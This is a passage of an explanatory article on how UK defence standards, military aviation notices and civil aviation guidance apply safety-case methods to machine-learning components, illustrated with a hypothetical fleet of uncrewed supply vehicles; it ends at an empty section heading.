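# Safety Cases for Machine Learning in Fast Military Procurement

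## What a military safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Most industries that run hazardous processes now use safety cases, and the British Ministry of Defence requires them for products, services and systems that could kill or injure someone. The practice suits equipment whose design is fixed before anyone depends on it, such as a ship's winch, a radar or the software in a flight control computer. Machine learning fits less easily because engineers train a component on data instead of writing out its behaviour, and the supplier may retrain it many times after delivery. Armed forces may also want the finished system in months. Whether a supplier can still make an honest safety case under those conditions depends on what the case must contain and whom it must persuade.

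### Claim, argument, evidence

The Ministry of Defence defines a safety case in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which is Part 1, Issue 8, of Defence Standard 00-056 (Def Stan 00-056). Clause 10.2.2 requires the contractor to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Together these must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A sound case for a truck on a fenced depot road therefore does not establish that the same truck is safe in a village market.

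An invented case for a ship's winch fits in four lines:

- Claim: a trained sailor using this winch on deck will not catch a hand in the drum.
- Argument: a hand can reach the drum only through the guard, and the drum cannot turn while the guard is open.
- Evidence: drawings and an inspection show no other gap wide enough for a hand.
- Evidence: in 500 trials under load, opening the guard stopped the drum every time.

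The argument, in the second line, explains why the test results bear on the claim and shows a critic what to challenge. A critic might ask whether the drum stops at once or runs on for half a second. A trial in which it ran on would be counter-evidence (evidence that could refute a safety claim), and the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to do engineering work capable of finding it. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a ministry procedure for project teams, extends this duty over the system's whole life, so people should keep trying to refute the case. The Nimrod review of 2009, which followed the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft, condemned the failure to do this.

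A real case splits its top claim into many smaller ones. Engineers usually draw the result as a diagram, though this doesn't make a weak argument stronger. The two usual notations are Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence. In Goal Structuring Notation, a claim is called a goal, a step of reasoning a strategy, and an item of evidence a solution, and there are further symbols for context and assumptions. Claims-Arguments-Evidence uses the ordinary terms in its name.

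The Ministry of Defence ranks arguments by strength, with deductive arguments first, inductive arguments second, and expert judgement or custom last. The conclusion of a deductive argument is already contained in the evidence, while an inductive argument extrapolates beyond it. Evidence about the product generally carries more weight than an appeal to how its makers developed it. The winch argument is close to deductive, since a mechanical lock either holds the drum or does not.

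The complete case may include databases and drawings that never leave the supplier. Officials normally read the safety case report, which summarizes the argument and evidence at one point in time. A commander gets an even shorter command summary that lists the assumptions and limits for safe use.

### From fixed methods to stated goals

A prescriptive standard specifies the method, such as which programming language to use, which tests to run and which records to keep. A goal-based standard states what the supplier must show and leaves the supplier to choose and justify the method. The Ministry's standard formerly numbered Def Stan 00-56 changed from prescriptive to goal-based.

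The Ministry of Defence's safety standard first appeared as an interim issue in April 1991. Issue 2, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996), replaced it in December of that year. The standards seller GlobalSpec lists Issue 2's scope as the "safety programme requirements" for defence systems. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) describes how Issue 3, dated 17 December 2004, stopped mandating specific processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems through explicit arguments and compelling evidence. Hamilton saw flexibility as the main benefit, especially for systems that use off-the-shelf components. A buyer cannot dictate how a commercial part is built when it has already been made. Hamilton also expected difficulty, because suppliers and buyers would both have to learn how to make and judge safety claims.

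On 29 April 2005 the Ministry declared its software standard, Def Stan 00-55, obsolete. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014), people expected Def Stan 00-56 to supply the missing guidance on safety-related software, but several attempts to write it achieved little. Meanwhile, the obsolete standard remained one of the most downloaded defence standards, and the Ministry decided to reissue it. Download counts do not show why people wanted the document, but the episode suggests that engineers who are free to choose a method often look for detailed instructions.

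By its own account, Issue 4 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) changed little from Issue 3, clarifying the text and removing the "interim" label. Its definition of a safety case matches the 2023 wording except for one comma. A Ministry of Defence bulletin confirms that Issue 6 kept the goal-based approach.

The main change in Issue 8, of 14 October 2023, was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall". The Ministry of Defence wanted to remove commercial ambiguity. "Should" marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement from which a supplier may depart only by agreement. The supplier must now analyse hazards, but can still choose the methods, tools and techniques, and must defend that choice in the safety case. For machine learning, which a few notes in Issue 8 mention by name, this means that no prescribed method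 rules out a neural network, but a supplier also cannot get one accepted just by following a prescribed method.

### What counts as safe, and how safe is enough

In Def Stan 00-056, safety concerns harm to people. The Ministry of Defence counts death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to health among its own staff and the general public. It uses the term "risk to life" for the likelihood and severity of such harm. The 2007 issue also counted material loss, but the 2023 issue excludes damage to equipment unless it puts people at risk. Injury that a weapon is designed to cause is also excluded, because the standard defines accidents as involving unintended harm.

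A military safety case covers effectiveness only where it affects risk to life. For example, a supply truck that keeps stopping for shadows becomes a safety problem when soldiers have to walk out under fire to restart it. The Ministry of Defence's *An Introduction to System Safety Management in the MOD* (2018), which staff call the White Book, makes the general point that performance and reliability become part of a system's safety once troops use it on operations.

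The White Book sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the lowest band are broadly acceptable, and the supplier can usually rely on established good practice to manage them. Risks in the highest band are unacceptable in any normal circumstances and must be reduced whatever the cost. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means that the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure is therefore still required if the effort and expense only slightly outweigh the expected benefit. If a cheap second camera would halve an uncrewed truck's collisions, the risk from a truck with one camera would not be ALARP. Building a private road for every truck would probably be grossly disproportionate. The comparison can involve putting a monetary value on lives, which the Ministry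 of Defence admits is emotive.

The White Book says higher risks may be tolerable in wartime, when the frequency of harm depends partly on what the enemy does. New equipment can also lower risk, as when an uncrewed truck replaces a crewed one and takes a driver off a mined road. For urgent purchases, the Ministry of Defence therefore treats having the equipment as part of making soldiers' exposure to risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This argument may justify accepting more remaining risk from the machine, but the safety work is still necessary, even if the team has to do it in less time.

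### Who decides, who checks, and when

Only an accountable person, a named official or officer with the power to make safety decisions, may rule that a system's risks are ALARP and tolerable; its supplier may not. One accountable person answers for acquiring the system and another for operating it, and the operator may add a separate safety case where local use differs from what the first case assumed. For dangerous military activities, the accountable person is called a duty holder. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex E* (2026), part of the department's safety policy, tells its organisations to pass up the chain of command any risk that they cannot make ALARP. The ministry's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026) also gives those in control of an activity authority to pause or stop it once its risk is no longer ALARP and tolerable. This authority matters for a component whose behaviour may change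 after fielding.

The Ministry of Defence accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case. The duty holder still decides whether to use the system, using the case to inform that decision.

An independent safety auditor gives the accountable person a second view. The Ministry appoints the auditor, a person or team from an outside organisation, and the supplier has no say in the choice. The auditor checks whether the safety work followed its plan and whether the results are correct and fit for purpose, and can see the supplier's underlying data on request. The auditor does not accept risk on anyone's behalf, but an official who decides against independent advice must justify the decision with argument and evidence. Some projects have no auditor, since Issue 8 provides for access only "if one is appointed".

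Work on the safety case continues throughout the life of the system, which British defence acquisition divides into six phases: Concept, Assessment, Demonstration, Manufacture, In-service and Disposal (CADMID). The safety case should begin in the first phase and grow through the rest. For a major project, the Ministry of Defence lists ten typical occasions for a new safety case report, from the outline business case through trials and entry into service to disposal. One is a significant change to the design, which on a warship may be a mid-life refit. A supplier who retrains a detector every month has to decide each time whether the change is significant. Def Stan 00-056 permits incremental development, but every requirement still applies.

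### How a learned component goes wrong

A learned component learns its behaviour from examples. To build a detector of people, engineers collect images, label those that contain a person, and feed them to a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong each answer is, and the training program changes the values slightly to lower the score. The engineers then test the network on images that were not used in training. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the Ministry's research laboratory, compares testing on the training images to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. Separate test images can also mislead, because engineers who keep tuning for a high score on one test set may end up with a network that does worse in the field, a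 fault called overfitting.

When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often trace the failure to a line of code that contradicts a requirement, and correct the line. A detector that misses a man kneeling under a poncho may have no bugs in its code. Nobody wrote a requirement about ponchos. The training images partly stand in for one, as Dstl explains, and perhaps none of them showed a kneeling man in a poncho. Engineers also can't tell from the failed test what to change. They can add such images and retrain, but retraining may alter many values at once and break something that used to work, which is why Dstl calls for new tests after every change of data, algorithm or hardware. A good score is inductive evidence, so the supplier has to argue that the results on the test images extend to the road.

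### Twenty supply vehicles

In a hypothetical fleet, twenty uncrewed vehicles carry supplies along tracks that people on foot also use, and each runs eight hours a day. A learned detector looks for people ahead and triggers a stop. The target is fewer than one collision with a person per 10,000 operating hours. The example assumes that each vehicle encounters one person per hour and hits everyone the detector misses. A miss is an encounter in which the detector fails to trigger the stop in time. Overlooking someone in one camera frame is not a miss if the detector still triggers the stop in time on the next frame.

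The fleet runs 20 × 8 = 160 hours a day, so it takes 62.5 days to reach 10,000 hours. In that time it has 10,000 encounters, and the target is fewer than one miss among them, so the probability of a miss must stay below 1 in 10,000 per encounter. With a detector that catches 99 people in 100, the fleet would hit 1.6 people a day. At 999 in 1,000, there would be a collision about every six days. Even a detector exactly at the limit would mean nearly six collisions a year, which an accountable person might well refuse to tolerate in peacetime.

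Both assumptions are crude. People jump aside, so some misses would injure no one. Encounters could also be far more frequent than one an hour. On a route through a busy village, with ten encounters an hour, meeting the same target would require a miss rate below 1 in 100,000.

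## What British defence standards ask of a learned component

The supplier of the twenty supply vehicles would work to two British standards. Def Stan 00-056 covers the safety of the whole vehicle. Def Stan 00-055, the reissued software standard, covers the vehicle's programmable elements, including the detector. The Ministry of Defence uses that term for anything implemented in software or programmable hardware. The current version of Def Stan 00-055 is the ministry's Issue 5, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). Neither standard seems to have a successor yet. A standards shop still lists the ministry's 2023 guidance on Def Stan 00-056 as current, and ministry officials were still citing Issue 5 of Def Stan 00-055 in February 2026.

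Four notes in Def Stan 00-056 mention machine learning. The Ministry of Defence provides notes to help suppliers meet the standard's requirements, which are the same for a neural network as for mechanical equipment. The notes are useful mainly because they show where officials expect suppliers of machine learning to struggle.

### Requirements that stop at the edge of the network

The Ministry of Defence requires a supplier to trace every safety requirement back to the hazard or rule behind it, and forward to evidence that the system meets it. If the hazard is a vehicle hitting someone, one requirement might be that the brakes come on within a fifth of a second of a stop signal. An engineer can point to the lines of code that send the brake command and to their tests, and an auditor can follow the whole chain. If a link is missing, nobody can tell how the detailed work helps to meet the requirement,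 and the hazard log, which records each hazard, its causes and the state of its controls, becomes unreliable.

The detector's requirements can be traced only a short way. A requirement might be to detect anyone on the track within 30 metres. The next level down is the network's parameters, and no engineer can say which of them are responsible for detecting a kneeling man. The ministry concedes in two of the notes that such tracing may be impossible for machine learning. The supplier must then preserve the intent of the requirement while breaking it down, record the approach in the safety management plan, and offer "alternative arguments" that the system implements the requirement. The notes do not describe what these arguments would be.

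A supplier could use the data to trace a hazard to test results. Engineers would divide "detect anyone on the track" into conditions: people standing, kneeling or lying down, by day and at dusk, in a helmet or under a poncho, near and far. The training images and a separate set of test images would both have to cover every condition, and the detector would get a score for each condition. An auditor could then trace the hazard to a condition, the condition to a folder of images, and the images to a score.

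This recovers much of the value of tracing, but it is weaker in one respect. A reviewer can work out from a line of code how it will handle untested inputs, but can't do the same from a folder of images of kneeling men, which is only a sample. The ministry also requires evidence that the set of safety requirements is complete, which for the detector depends on whether somebody thought to include cases such as people wearing ponchos.

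### Records that let someone repeat the work

The Ministry of Defence expects every safety case to be backed by an "information set", the supplier's store of design and analysis data. The set must be complete enough for others to review and repeat all the safety-related work, and it must match the equipment delivered. For a winch, it consists of drawings, calculations and test sheets. For the detector, it would consist of the images, their labels, the training program with its settings, and the finished network, with a new set for each release. A supplier that retrains monthly for ten years would have 120 sets to maintain.

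Officials anticipated this problem in a note, which warns that large, fast-changing data sets, such as those of machine learning components, "will present particular challenges", and advises early planning with the ministry. If keeping everything accessible would cost too much, the supplier has to discuss the options with officials. The note does not mention the further problem of commercial networks. Engineers often start from a network that another company has trained, and that company may refuse to release the images it used. The supplier can then repeat only the last stage of the training, and would have to agree with the ministry what to do about the rest.

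### Surprises, and what they count for

When a supplier uses new technology, the Ministry of Defence requires it to consider how previously unseen failure modes might contribute to hazards. Suppliers cannot list failures that nobody has seen, but a later note suggests a more practical approach of closer monitoring and more frequent analysis for fast-moving technologies. Suppliers must also consider the harm that normal functions can do, which for the detector includes overlooking a man without malfunctioning.

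Monitoring a driverless vehicle needs some thought, because a truck that clips someone at night may carry on, and depot staff may not hear about it for days, if ever. The ministry notes that with remote systems it may not be obvious whether or where an incident has happened, and calls automated logging and analysis a vital tool.

The ministry also accepts that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed. Engineers have to analyse each unexpected behaviour and decide whether it is part of the design or is unsafe and so counts as counter-evidence. Suppose a supply vehicle in a trial stops for a scarecrow. This is unexpected but harmless, at least when the vehicle is not under fire. It then brakes very late for a man carrying a door. Because it stops in time, this does not count as a miss under the fleet's definition. But the late braking may mean that the detector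 has trouble with people whose outline is partly hidden, which is a reason to doubt the claim.

Every learned detector misses some people, so a supplier can describe any particular miss as inevitable. The remedy is to decide before the trial which results would refute the claim. For the fleet, the limit is one miss in 10,000 encounters. A detector exactly at that limit would have only about a 1 in 100 chance of missing anyone in its first 100 encounters, so one miss that early is strong evidence against the claim, however the supplier explains it. Def Stan 00-056 does not require anyone to set such thresholds in advance, though an accountable person could insist on them.

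The ministry also requires diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. For the detector, a supplier might combine scores on stored images, track trials with dummies, simulation and a study of near misses. The items need to be able to fail for different reasons. Three sets of test images from the same valley in the same dry summer will all lack snow, so similar scores on all three would not show that the detector works in snow.

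A detector typically passes a number to the rest of the vehicle, such as a 60 per cent probability that a shape is a person, and a separate program has to decide whether that is enough to brake. Where artificial intelligence (AI) passes on such uncertain data, the ministry puts more weight on the command summary. A commander can do little with "60 per cent", so a statement such as "Do not use in fog" is more useful.

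### Six objectives for anything programmable

Def Stan 00-055 deals with the programmable parts on their own. Its six objectives appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a guide for people who buy and build munitions. The right-hand column applies them to the supply vehicle.

| Objective for the programmable element | What it could mean for the detector |
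|---|---|
| Define safety requirements that manage its contribution to hazards | Miss fewer than 1 person in 10,000 encounters, on stated tracks, in stated light and weather |
| Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down | Show that the requirements on images, labels and scores still amount to not hitting people |
| Demonstrate that it satisfies the requirements | Measure the miss rate in encounters like those on the tracks |
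| Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including the generation and use of data | Search for kinds of people the detector overlooks and for wrong labels, and limit the harm a miss can do |
| Match the confidence in all this to the element's contribution to risk | Ask for stronger evidence if nothing else on the vehicle can trigger a stop |
| Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour | Prevent or control any change the detector makes to itself in use |

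A learned component fits these objectives fairly easily. The reference to data covers faulty training images fairly well, though it may have been written with maps and configuration files in mind. Adaptive behaviour needs a definition. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, uses "adaptive" for systems that adjust their behaviour from real-time feedback. A detector that engineers retrain at the factory and freeze before delivery is not adaptive in that sense. The supplier has to manage each new version as a design change.

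The objective on confidence is the difficult one. For ordinary software, suppliers turn it into a list of tasks using an integrity level, a grade that rises with the harm a failure could do. A higher grade requires more reviews, more tests and more independence, so the effort roughly matches the danger. A neural network has no detailed requirements to compare with the code, so some of these tasks cannot be done, and the grade no longer reliably matches effort to danger.

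The Ministry of Defence aims to keep Def Stan 00-055 "technology agnostic", but admits in a note that it will probably never manage this completely. For a technology that the standard doesn't cover, the supplier must propose a mitigation strategy based on a "sensible application" of the assurance requirements, and the project's safety committee must agree to it. This is a reasonable fallback, but for machine learning it means the committee may have to settle questions that the standard leaves open.

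### Civil standards and the military delta

Britain has no military standard for how to develop software or programmable hardware. The supplier proposes a civil one, explains how it will meet the objectives of Def Stan 00-055, and seeks the agreement of the accountable person. According to the Ministry of Defence, Def Stan 00-055 already contains instructions for adopting three civil standards, in this order of preference:

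- IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems
- DO-178C, or its predecessor DO-178B, for aircraft software
- DO-254, for electronic hardware in aircraft

Suppliers use the two aircraft standards together with ARP4754, which covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. A supplier who follows the adoption instructions saves time, because the committee behind Def Stan 00-055 has already checked these standards against its own. Anyone who picks a different standard should get an independent body to do that check. For example, the maker of the supply vehicle would probably choose ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The ministry gives it as an example of good civil practice in Def Stan 00-056, but it is not on the list of three, so the maker should get the independent check.

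A supplier that follows a civil standard perfectly may still lack some of the evidence it needs, because the standard was written for civil use. The Ministry of Defence calls this gap the "military delta" and attributes it to the specialised environment in which the armed forces operate. It expects the supplier to close the gap with stricter practice or with requirements from another standard.

For the detector, the gap is in the images. A carmaker's test set has cyclists, pushchairs and people in bright jackets under street lamps. Along a supply track there may be soldiers in camouflage lying still at dusk, with smoke drifting across. Few carmakers have to detect people who are trying not to be seen, so a network trained on city streets could pass every civil test and still be nearly useless on the track. More rigorous coding would not help, because the supplier needs images of soldiers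 in camouflage and will have to get them taken.

DO-178C, the civil standard, also has a gap for neural networks even in civil use. It depends on detailed requirements that engineers can trace to code, and a neural network does not have them. The supplier of a military detector therefore has to fill this gap as well as those specific to military use.

### A code of practice about coding errors

DCOP 109 applies to ordnance, munitions and explosives, so it would not govern the supply vehicles, but it would matter to the maker of a guided munition with a learned target recogniser. The Ministry of Defence first issued it in August 2024 and revised it in February 2026. It says the "only viable method" of mitigating hazards from coding errors in munitions is a rigorous development process, covering both management and engineering.

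Software does not wear out, but a coding error makes it fail in the same way every time a particular combination of inputs and settings occurs. Most programs allow too many combinations for anyone to test them all, so passing a set of tests cannot prove that no errors remain. The sensible course is therefore to avoid making errors in the first place, taking more care where a failure would do more harm.

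Much of this holds for a learned component, since a frozen network will normally give the same answer when it receives exactly the same image again, and nobody can test every image. The conclusion carries over less well. Rigour works on ordinary code because a reviewer can check the design against the requirement and then the code against the design, but no reviewer can look at a single value in a network and say that it is wrong.

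Suppose that one person in 2,000 on the supply tracks is kneeling under a poncho, and that the detector misses half of these people and nobody else. It then misses one person in 4,000, which is two and a half times the limit, and the fleet would have a collision about every 25 days. A code review would find nothing wrong. Testing might not expose the fault either, because the detector has about a 61 per cent chance of missing nobody in a test of 2,000 random encounters.

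A rigorous process could still have caught the failure if the rigour had gone into the data. A careful team that listed ponchos among its conditions would have photographed a few hundred people kneeling in them and seen within an hour that the component missed half. "Rigorous development" is therefore still good advice for a learned component, if it includes deciding which images to collect, checking the labels and keeping the test images away from the training team. DCOP 109 mentions none of these steps, nor machine learning itself.

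The word "only" is harder to defend. Careful data work makes blind spots less likely but cannot confirm that none remain. The safety case for a learned component must therefore rely more on measured performance, and on other parts of the system that limit the damage when the component is wrong. The ministry's general standard, Def Stan 00-056, supports this approach. It tells suppliers to eliminate a hazard if they can, and to look next at substitution and engineering controls. It also says that tests are ordinarily the preferable evidence that a system meets a safety requirement. Someone who read only DCOP 109 might not guess this, but the two documents are compatible because DCOP 109 concerns hidden errors in code, while Def Stan 00-056 concerns requirements in general.

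### What the aviation regulator advises

The most specific British advice on learned components comes from the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (RN/2024/01), a short, provisional notice issued in 2024. The regulator described AI and machine learning as "inherently non-deterministic" and asked for reliability, robustness and fail-safe modes. Where no suitable standard existed, it told developers to rely on established safety principles and gather evidence through rigorous trials, testing and evaluation. It promised aviation-specific standards "in due course".

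Twenty months later the Military Aviation Authority replaced that notice with RN/2025/04, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). The new notice drops the phrase about non-determinism, which is an improvement because a frozen network can give repeatable answers that people still cannot predict. It also drops the promise of bespoke standards and directs developers to outside work, including guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator and a University of York method for building safety cases around machine learning. The authority treats AI as one more development method whose output needs enough evidence of the right type.

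It advises early projects to train on large, high-quality data sets, then freeze the model and use it only within a defined operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system is claimed to be safe. It also advises designers to reduce the aircraft's reliance on the learned component, for example by adding a conventionally built monitor that keeps the system's behaviour within bounds. It does not forbid systems that keep adapting in flight, but the authority expects "significant certification challenges" for any that perform safety functions.

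The aviation regulator has moved away from relying on trials for evidence. It now says that testing a learned component in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible, and that such testing is no substitute for development assurance, meaning confidence that comes from how engineers built the component. The munitions code, DCOP 109, contains a similar argument but omits the regulator's conclusion that developers should acknowledge that the component may behave anomalously and design for it. The regulator also says developers should keep watching for counter-evidence once the aircraft is in service.

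Two other points would be worth borrowing for the supply vehicles. First, the authority wants safety cases to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of risk. A supplier would then write that the detector probably misses between one person in 8,000 and one in 40,000 (the figures are invented). An accountable person could see that the worse end of the range breaks the limit, which they could not see from a single figure of one in 18,000. Second, the authority suggests that where AI replaces a person or an older program, the existing performance target may still apply, provided the new system does at least as well overall. For the vehicles, the comparison would be with a soldier at the wheel. This test is attractive, but it requires knowing how often soldiers driving on such tracks hit people, and there may be no useful record for a new route in a new theatre.

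The notice also draws on JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI. The authority singles out reliability from the policy's ethical principles and asks for clear performance targets that developers show they have met, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. It also cites the policy's section on requirements and recommends using a combination of hazard analysis, performance requirements, data requirements, the approach to learning, and verification and validation to show that a system does what its users need. This comes closer than anything in Def Stan 00-056 to describing the "alternative arguments" that a supplier must offer when tracing fails. A supplier of ground vehicles could reasonably adopt the same list.

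All of this is advice. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), a web page last updated in August 2026, still lists the 2025 notice but states that such notices are not regulatory requirements. The Military Aviation Authority (2026) plans further guidance on AI and autonomy, which it expects to be advisory too, in line with civil regulators' approach. Developers of aircraft that need certification are still supposed to agree their approach with the authority case by case. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need certification, scrutiny depends partly on the danger to other people, so a small drone over an empty range may need less evidence than a large one over a town.

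### How much evidence is enough

These documents do not prevent the supplier from putting a learned detector on the supply vehicle. The detector and its stop command form a safety function, a control meant to prevent harm. The Ministry of Defence requires a minimum integrity or a probability of failure for such a function, for example one miss in 10,000 encounters. But the ministry does not specify how confident anyone must be that the detector achieves that probability. A supplier could find no misses in 3,000 test encounters or in 300,000, and claim in either case to have met the requirement.

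ALARP governs how far a supplier must reduce a risk, but not how well the supplier must know that risk. An integrity level does not reliably set that requirement either, for the reasons already given. Def Stan 00-056 even allows estimates in words where numbers are impracticable, provided that the supplier justifies them and the ministry agrees. In a hurried project, an estimate such as "remote" takes less time to produce than a miss rate.

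The Ministry of Defence's DCOP 109 requires the design organisation to propose the extent and depth of the software safety evidence, and to agree it with the accountable person before signing the contract. It lists this as one of the two requirements that projects most often overlook, and warns that without such an agreement the evidence tends to be poor or missing. An independent body with software safety expertise then checks the evidence against that agreement. Anything the supplier cites as evidence should be open to inspection, which could be difficult to arrange for a detector built on another company's network.

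This arrangement suits a goal-based standard, and it probably works well enough for familiar software, since both sides know roughly what a given integrity level involves. They know much less about what it involves for a learned component. Before the contract, the supplier may not know how well the detector will perform on military tracks, and the official may never have judged a neural network. Two accountable persons could reach very different agreements over identical vehicles, and both would comply. An independent evaluator might think the less demanding agreement far too weak, but could not point to a figure in either standard that it fails to meet.

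For the twenty vehicles, a useful agreement would state the number of test encounters, how many must take place at dusk or involve people in camouflage, how many misses would invalidate the claim, and how much of the testing the supplier must repeat after retraining. Each of these numbers affects the price and the delivery date, so a buyer who wants the vehicles within months has a strong incentive to leave them vague, and the standards allow this.

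## Why DO-178C does not fit neural networks, and what aviation is adding

DO-178C is one of the three civil standards for which Def Stan 00-055 has ready-made adoption instructions. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011 for aircraft software, and Europe uses the same text under the name ED-12C. It works well for conventional programs, and following one through the standard first makes it easier to see where the standard stops working for a neural network.

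### From hazard to test

System engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed. The severity of the worst effect sets the software level, aviation's version of an integrity level, and that level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
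| B | Hazardous: a few people killed or seriously hurt | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

An objective is something the developer has to show, for instance that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but someone other than the developer has to verify 30 objectives at level A, compared with 5 at level C. The largest step is from level D to level C. At level D, developers test the finished software against its main requirements and don't have to show how the code meets more detailed ones.

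A jet's thrust reversers, for example, turn engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. One system requirement is that they must never open in flight. Engineers derive from this a software requirement that the reversers open only if the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. A low-level requirement then specifies the two signals and how to combine them, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. Testers write their tests from the requirements, and reviewers check every link in both directions. If a line of code doesn't trace back to a requirement, the developer has to justify or remove it.

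Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests ran. If the tests never ran a line, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may be unnecessary. Statement coverage means that every statement has run at least once, and decision coverage means that every decision has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

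The difference matters if a programmer types "or" instead of "and":

| Test | Weight on wheels | Lever pulled | Correct program ("and") | Faulty program ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Opens | Opens |
| 2 | No | No | Stays shut | Stays shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | Stays shut | Opens |
| 4 | No | Yes | Stays shut | Opens |

Tests 1 and 2 achieve decision coverage, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC needs tests 1, 3 and 4. Only the lever changes between tests 1 and 3, and only the weight on the wheels changes between tests 1 and 4. Test 4 reveals the fault, because the program opens the reversers in the air. For a decision with 20 conditions, MC/DC needs about 21 tests, while trying every combination would take more than a million.

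### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network runs on ordinary code that multiplies and adds, layer after layer, and a programmer can trace each step to a written instruction. But no low-level requirement explains the values that the code multiplies. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, says that tracing breaks down because people cannot interpret these values. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace.

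They also point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A developer could replace every value in the detector with a random number, rerun that test and report the same coverage, even though the detector could no longer recognise anybody. MC/DC adds little because the code contains hardly any decisions.

Much of the specification now lies in the training images. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which compares five small networks for a runway steering system. Each network estimates an aircraft's position and heading on the runway from camera images. Other researchers had trained four of them on images from one condition each (morning, afternoon, overcast or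 night) and the fifth on images from all four. The morning network had an error score (lower is better) of 2.3 on new morning images and 103.4 on night images. The network trained on all four conditions scored between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. A reviewer who read only the code that runs these networks could not tell that the morning network was nearly useless at night.

Developers train networks on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for safety-critical equipment, and then convert them to run on a small onboard computer. Tests done before the conversion therefore check a slightly different program from the one that runs on the aircraft.

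### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers the planned work that shows that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also meet its requirements, handle inputs it has not seen before, and tolerate disturbances. EASA set out objectives for this work in a concept paper and describes them as usable but not definitive. The paper's second issue dates from March 2024.

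Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds another V before the implementation V, making a W. The first V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained network. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, all of Airbus Defence and Space, 2025) works through the first V for two hypothetical military systems. One is a tanker aircraft whose network finds the receiving fighter in camera images to help guide the refuelling boom.

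The tanker requirements show how a requirement can be traced to data. At system level, the network must work in clear and cloudy skies. The next level turns this into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. The data requirements then give each condition a quarter of the images in most of the data sets, and every image is labelled with its lighting condition. An auditor could trace the sky requirement to specific images. The auditor would also notice that there are no night images, so the safety case could not support refuelling at night.

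Equal shares make it easy to compare conditions, but they distort the overall score. To estimate performance in service, the supplier has to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

overall miss rate = sum over all conditions of (share of encounters × miss rate in that condition)

The detector in the earlier example misses half the people kneeling under ponchos and nobody else. If such people made up a quarter of a test set, its miss rate would be 12.5 per cent. On the supply tracks, where they make up one in 2,000, it would be 0.025 per cent. The fleet's limit of 0.01 per cent applies to the second figure, whose accuracy depends on the estimate of how common such people are there.

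The Airbus engineers did not have enough real footage to cover all the conditions, so their plan adds images from a simulator. Their sample requirements, which are illustrative and not a finished specification, allow real or simulated images in every data set, including the test sets, and set no minimum share of real ones. An accountable person should ask for such a minimum before relying on the test scores.

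Checks on training are mostly about records. The developer documents the network's design, loss function, settings and data so that an auditor can establish how a particular version was produced. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software. Developers who claim that the training process itself produces a safe model must qualify the tools, which means showing that the tools are trustworthy enough for that claim.

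Evidence of generalisation, the ability to handle new inputs, is harder to produce. EASA asks for a quantified bound, such as 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate across the operating domain is below a stated figure. To establish the bound, the developer needs independent test data, and a great deal of it if the figure is very low. Even a valid bound applies only to conditions like those in the test data. The developer also tests robustness, which for the tanker means using pictures with different clouds behind the fighter, or with the boom hiding part or all of the fighter.

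In the last part, the developer has to show that the network performs no worse once it has been converted for the onboard computer and installed. Suppose engineers round the detector's values so that it fits into the vehicle's memory. A kneeling man who scored 0.61 on the workstation might now score 0.59, just under a braking threshold of 0.60. If the computer later changes, the developer must analyze which evidence to produce again.

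### A standard still in draft

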